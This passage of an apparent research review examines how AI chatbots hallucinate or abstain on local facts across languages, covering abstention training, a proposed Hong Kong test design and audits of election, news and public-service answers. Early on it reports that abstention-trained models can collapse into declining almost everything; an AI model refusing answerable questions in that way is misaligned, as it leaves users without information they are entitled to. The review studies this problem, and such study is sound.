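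On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (*c* = 0.8) cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must have declined at least 73% of the problems. That is reasonable for problems it could seldom solve, but a chatbot that declined as often would leave most questions unanswered.

The simple version of this training is fragile. In a maze task where a "safe" square stood for abstaining, models given a reward of 0.3 or more for using the square soon stopped trying to reach the goal, while models given 0.1 hardly ever used it. Language models trained this way could also end up declining everything. Arora and colleagues avoided this by changing the training objective so that a model that always declines still has a strong incentive to start solving problems again.

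The collapse was most likely when the model rarely succeeded at the start. Success would also be rare on questions about places with little documentation, so developers who reward a model for abstaining on these questions should check that it still answers the ones it knows. None of the experiments covered factual questions about places.

### A test for one locality

A Hong Kong resident could not learn from any of these tests whether a chatbot would admit that it doesn't know when the Tsing Shek library opened. A team that knows the district could build a test for this with a few hundred questions.

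The questions should come in pairs that differ as little as possible except in whether they have an answer. If the answerable questions were about famous buildings and the unanswerable ones about obscure-sounding places, a model could do well by declining anything obscure. Xie and colleagues matched their questions by length and similarity of meaning. For a district, the pairs could be closer:

| Kind of test | Answerable | Unanswerable |
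|---|---|---|
| Supplied passages | Five passages, including the minutes that give 1987 | The same passages, with the minutes replaced by those of another meeting |
| Existence | A small museum that exists | An invented museum with an equally plausible name |
| Memory | A sports centre that opened in 2015 and that the model knows | A sports centre that opened after the model's training text ended |
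| Wording | When did the library in 青石, Hong Kong, open? | When did the 青石 library open? |

The memory pair is the hardest to make. A recent opening is useful because the model can't have learned its date. For older facts, the tester can ask the question several times in each language and require an answer each time. If the model usually gives the right date, a refusal in the main test is a false abstention.

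Local people should write the questions, in standard written Chinese, Cantonese, English and the mixture that residents use, instead of translating one version into the rest. They are more likely to know that another town shares the name or that the library moved in 1997. They should also check that an invented museum does not exist by asking the district office and long-time residents as well as searching the web in both languages, because a real place can be missing from the web.

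Every answer needs a dated source. Questions about facts that can change should also include a date, as in "When did the library close on Sundays in March 2026?", because the answer to "When does the library close on Sundays?" may change. A fact found only on a single plaque is still usable if testers record that the plaque is the only source, because they can then separate what the model might have read from what it could not have.

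Graders have to recognise a refusal however it is worded. Orca 2 13B gave the required "I don't know" to 3.2% of NoMIRACL's unanswerable English questions. It refused another 9.2% with different wording, which a program looking for the exact phrase would have missed. A Cantonese reply might be 唔知 ("don't know"), 唔清楚 ("not sure") or 搵唔到資料 ("can't find any information"), and a formal one might be 無法確認 ("unable to confirm"). Since models used as judges can be unreliable outside English, two native speakers should grade at least a sample of the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

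These tests also need rules for scoring mixed replies. "應該係1992年，不過唔肯定" ("It should be 1992, but I'm not certain") gives the user a date, so it should count as an answer. "There is no library in Tsing Shek" should count as a false statement, not an abstention. A reply that declines to give the date but invents an architect should count as an abstention, with the false detail recorded separately.

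A measured hallucination rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way with 200 pairs, and about 13 with 50. The tester should report both the hallucination rate and the false abstention rate for each language and each kind of test, because an average could hide important differences. For example, a model might hallucinate on 20% of the unanswerable questions in both standard Chinese and Cantonese, but falsely abstain on 15% of the answerable ones in standard Chinese and 45% in Cantonese. It would be no more likely to invent an answer in Cantonese, but people who write in Cantonese would miss many answers that it gives in standard Chinese.

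## Audits of public chatbots and studies of readers

In nearly all the tests so far, researchers questioned a model under controlled conditions. Someone who asks a chatbot where to vote or when a library opened is using a whole product, with live web search, hidden instructions from the developer and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations, any of which can change the answer. An audit puts realistic questions to the current product and checks the replies, so its results are closer to what people receive.

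Auditors cannot control a public chatbot or the web it searches, and both can change between one question and the next, so nobody can repeat an audit exactly. Auditors also seldom know why an answer was wrong, since the chatbot may have searched badly, misread a page or not searched at all.

Most of these audits count false and outdated statements, and some also count omissions. The study of news assistants also counts claims that the cited source does not support. Few of the audits count hallucinations as such.

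### Election rules in English and Spanish

Questions about election rules are a good test of whether a chatbot knows local facts. In the United States, the rules differ between states and often between counties, they change from one election to the next, and an official source records the right answer. These questions resemble the region-conditional questions in INCLUDE-2.0, except that a wrong answer could cause someone to lose their vote.

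In June 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, asked six models about voting in ten states. They asked 20 questions per state, each in English and Spanish, with web search switched on. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voter questions, and five were based on false or misleading claims. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) analyses the 2,400 answers.

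The researchers used official sources to write reference answers to the ordinary questions. A language model then flagged possible faults in the replies, and seven analysts graded the replies by hand. A reply with the right core answer counted as incomplete if a voter who followed it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

By this standard, 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish ones were accurate and complete. The difference is 16 percentage points, or more than a fifth of the English figure, though the report's summary calls it "16 percent". One passage in the report gives 14 points, which doesn't match its other results. About ten of the 16 points came from incomplete answers. The other six came from outdated or false answers, which made up 12% of the total in English and 18% in Spanish.

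| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | more than 20 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | more than 20 |

With 900 ordinary answers in each language, the overall gap is far too large to be due to chance. Each model's score is based on only 150 answers per language, so the smaller drops for GPT-5.5 and Grok are less certain. Gemini's drop is large enough to show that a good score in English doesn't guarantee a good one in Spanish.

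Many of the errors were outdated rules. In 2026, Arizona voters whose ballot signature fails a check have five calendar days after Election Day to fix it. Every model except Gemini gave the earlier limit of five business days. Bang and colleagues would class this as outdated knowledge rather than hallucination, but a voter who relied on it could still miss the deadline. Muse Spark also twice gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November.

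Answers were also more likely to include a detail when the question asked about it directly. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but in 2026 a ballot without it can still count if the signature matches. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. On three broader questions about voting by mail, 4 of 36 did.

The gap between English and Spanish nearly disappeared on questions built around false claims, where the models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. By contrast, the small models in SWORD and Multi-Hall-SA accepted many more false statements outside English. But most of the claims in these Spanish and English questions concerned well-known controversies that journalists had already checked. Only Grok refuted a vaguer claim about ballot harvesting in North Carolina.

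The researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, so the 71% is not an estimate for the whole country. They also asked each question once, and they reached every model except Muse Spark through a developer interface, which may lack the instructions and safeguards of the consumer apps. The choice of product could greatly affect the answers. Government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations on ordinary questions, whereas States United, an American pro-democracy group, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time. The two groups measured different things, so the comparison only hints that the apps and the developer interface behave differently.

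### Why the Spanish answers were worse

An earlier investigation by Proof News and its partners also found a disparity between English and Spanish. Gemini began its English answer about voter fraud by explaining that such fraud is extremely rare, but began its Spanish answer with a list of ways to root it out.

ISD reports that one of its researchers has suggested that models are less precise in Spanish because fewer sources are available. That may be part of the reason, but the models cited much the same mix of sources in both languages.

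A failure to search is another possible cause. Only a third of the uncited answers to ordinary questions were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. On the false-claim questions, about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers had no linked source. If the same shares of answers to ordinary questions lacked sources, about 64% of the Spanish answers with sources would be complete, compared with about 72% in English. Missing searches would then account for roughly half the gap between the languages, though the questions on which models skip the search may also differ in other ways.

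Literal translation caused some of the other errors, such as models confusing polling places with county election offices. De la Fuente and colleagues found that Spanish answers were about as long as English ones, or longer, so shorter replies didn't cause the omissions.

The facts in this audit are recorded mainly in English, so Spanish speakers are at a disadvantage. English speakers have the same problem with the Tsing Shek library, where the fact they need is recorded in another language. American elections also come with voter guides, official websites and heavy news coverage. Nobody publishes a guide to the history of a district library, so the error rate for such facts could easily be higher.

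### News questions in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much wider audit with the BBC, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. With each question, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers.

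The audit found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included answers with no sources and claims that the cited page did not support. Accuracy problems came next, at 20%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, and the other three assistants in 30% to 37%. The assistants refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions broadcasters had added.

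The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and the share with a significant accuracy problem from 8% to 40%. EBU warns that the study was not designed to rank languages. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers, so a figure of 45% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Chance alone cannot explain the full range, but some journalists may have graded more strictly than others. The broadcasters' websites also differ in how easily an assistant can search them.

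The questions were mostly about world news, such as American tariffs and the war in Yemen, so the results provide little evidence of how well assistants handle local facts. They do show that assistants tended to rely on English sources. Assistants left out links more often when they answered in other languages than in English. Georgia's public broadcaster reported that most answers relied on English summaries even though the question had named the broadcaster's own site.

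When Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT in French whether Trump was starting a trade war, it named Canada and Mexico as the main targets. When a Belgian broadcaster asked Perplexity in Dutch, it named the European Union. This contrast can't show that language or location caused the difference, because the assistants were different and each had instructions to use news from the broadcaster's country.

The BBC had run an earlier round of its own, and the share of answers in its sample with significant problems fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the later one.

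### When the search returns the wrong article

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) came closer to explaining such errors. It describes a two-week audit in February in which six commercial chatbots answered all of 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories from six regional services.

Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for the English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish services, but 79.3% for Hindi, where all six chatbots did worst. The researchers used language models to sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in another 32.7% it had answered from a different source on the same topic. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always answered correctly.

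One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English industry website that gave 10–12%. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. This resembles the Arabic-English study of official websites, where English passages displaced the correct Arabic one. It is consistent with the query-language preference found in WALDO, because the model in WALDO received both articles, while these chatbots often didn't retrieve the Hindi one.

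In the sailors example, the chatbot's answer of 10% was graded wrong because it differed from the BBC's figure, but the chatbot's own source supported it, and the grading doesn't establish which figure is true. Some of the 32.7% may therefore be disagreements between sources. The BBC also restricts AI companies' access to its site, so chatbots that comply are at a disadvantage. All the questions were sent from servers in the United States, which may have skewed the searches towards English pages. The multiple-choice format also raised the scores, as accuracy fell by 16–17% in a check without answer options.

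A smaller test added a false detail to each of the North American questions. Four leading chatbots had scored 88% to 96% on the original questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. Gemini 3 Pro detected 80% of the false details but answered 55% of the questions correctly. Similarly, the reasoning models in the abstention tests identified missing information but still tried to solve the problem.

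### The same question every day

ISD asked each question once, so its results can't show whether a chatbot's answers change from day to day. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested this in 2026 by asking leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions.

Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current. Several also gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. This is similar to giving the mainland town's date for the library in Hong Kong, because in both cases the statement is true of a different place. There were few outright failures of consistency, though one model abandoned a coherent answer.

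Because chatbots answer inconsistently, an audit that asks a question once may get a different result the next day. If a chatbot gets a deadline right on seven days out of ten, a user who asks once has a 30% chance of being misled, and an audit that asks once records only a success or a failure. This chance variation largely averages out over hundreds of questions, as in the ISD study. The result for a single question is more reliable when many models make the same mistake, as they did with Arizona's deadline.

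A chatbot's answer to the same question can change because of new search results, a product update or randomness in how the model generates text. An auditor could partly separate these causes by asking the question several times within an hour and saving the pages the chatbot cites each time.

In August 2026, Full Fact reported that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims both before and after it published fact-checks of them.

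### What government testers found in ten languages

Government AI safety institutes have run joint tests in several languages, but these were laboratory tests, mainly of safety. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Singapore-led exercise in which two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, were tested on requests involving crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to bypass safeguards. The researchers measured how often replies were acceptable, so the exercise gives no rate of factual error for any language.

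The human reviewers recorded false statements when they noticed them, and they saw more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Asked in Telugu whether a man living in Yokohama was a certain person's biological father, one model gave him a birth year and a career as a film star, then switched to English and described the actress Reese Witherspoon as living in Reykjavik. These observations are strong evidence that such failures happen, but they don't show how often, and both models are now old.

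The Cantonese results are more directly relevant to the Hong Kong examples. Both models seemed to understand the questions but rarely replied fully in Cantonese. One answered entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. The other used Mandarin for 43% of its replies and a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin for 42%. The reviewer found that the models had trouble matching names written in Cantonese to the right person, which led to completely irrelevant answers. If a model made the same mistake with 青石, it could describe the wrong town in fluent prose.

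Automatic grading hid some of the differences. An earlier account of the exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), notes that the automated scores looked fairly similar across languages until people read the replies. Vij and colleagues report 18.9% disagreement between human and machine graders in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The graders were judging safety, but their disagreement fits the earlier results on model judges.

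A later joint exercise tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, added a measure of how many replies were free of hallucination. They count made-up tool names and task details as hallucinations, so this measure too covers more than false statements about the world.

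### Do readers notice?

Invented facts do more harm when readers believe them, and surveys suggest that many would. In BBC research that the EBU cites, just over a third of British adults said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, rising to almost half of those under 35. In a September 2025 survey of 4,189 British adults by the consumer group Which?, about half of AI search users and two-thirds of frequent users said they trust it to a "great" or "reasonable" extent.

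How much people say they trust a system is weak evidence of what they do with a particular answer. Research by the Open Data Institute, reported in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, suggests that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems, either because they miss the signs of an error or because they rate the system's judgement above their own. Neither this research nor the surveys compare languages.

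In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou counted expressions of certainty and doubt in model answers in five languages. The models often sounded certain when they were wrong. They expressed doubt most in Japanese and certainty most in German and Mandarin. The researchers then measured how often people relied on answers with such expressions. People were significantly more likely to disregard an expression of doubt in Japanese than in English.

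A Japanese answer that begins with the equivalent of "I think" may therefore do less to make users cautious than an English answer that begins the same way, perhaps because Japanese speakers often use such phrases out of politeness. Training a model to hedge equally often in every language would not make its users equally cautious.

The experiment concerns confident wording, which is easy to confuse with fluent wording. Good grammar is not evidence that a date is correct, as the theory section explained, but readers might treat it as evidence. To test this, researchers could show two groups of Hong Kong residents the false date 1992, one in natural Cantonese and the other in clumsy Cantonese, with equal certainty, and count how many in each group check it. If clumsy wording makes people suspicious, improving a model's Cantonese without improving its knowledge of Hong Kong could lead more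 people to believe its mistakes.

### Machine-translated articles in small Wikipedias

Readers who can't judge a text can also pass its errors on. "How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral" (Jacob Judah, *MIT Technology Review*, 2025) describes the Wikipedia in Greenlandic, a language with some 57,000 speakers. Kenneth Wehr, who took over managing the site, found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of its articles, many with machine translation. He asked for the edition to be closed, and Wikimedia's language committee agreed in 2025.

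Greenlandic is an extreme case but not the only one. Volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated to Judah that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. They know the editions well, but nobody has checked every article. The harm to the encyclopedias themselves is still well documented. Readers get garbled or false text, and the few volunteers who know the language have to spend their time deleting it.

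The effect of poorly translated Wikipedia articles on later language models is still conjecture. It is plausible because developers train on Wikipedia, which can be one of the largest collections of online text in a very small language. A model that learns Greenlandic from bad translations could write worse Greenlandic, and people could then use it to produce more articles. But developers filter their training text, and poor articles may be a small part of what a model learns from. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the translated articles and comparing the results.

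Bad Wikipedia articles could also distort the tests, because several studies in earlier sections took their reference answers from Wikipedia in each language. If a mistranslated article dates a library to 1978 instead of 1987, a model that correctly answers 1987 will be marked wrong. Ul Islam and colleagues reduced this risk by using only longer articles with a history of collaborative editing, but that rule also excludes many articles in the smallest editions, where reliable tests are already scarce.
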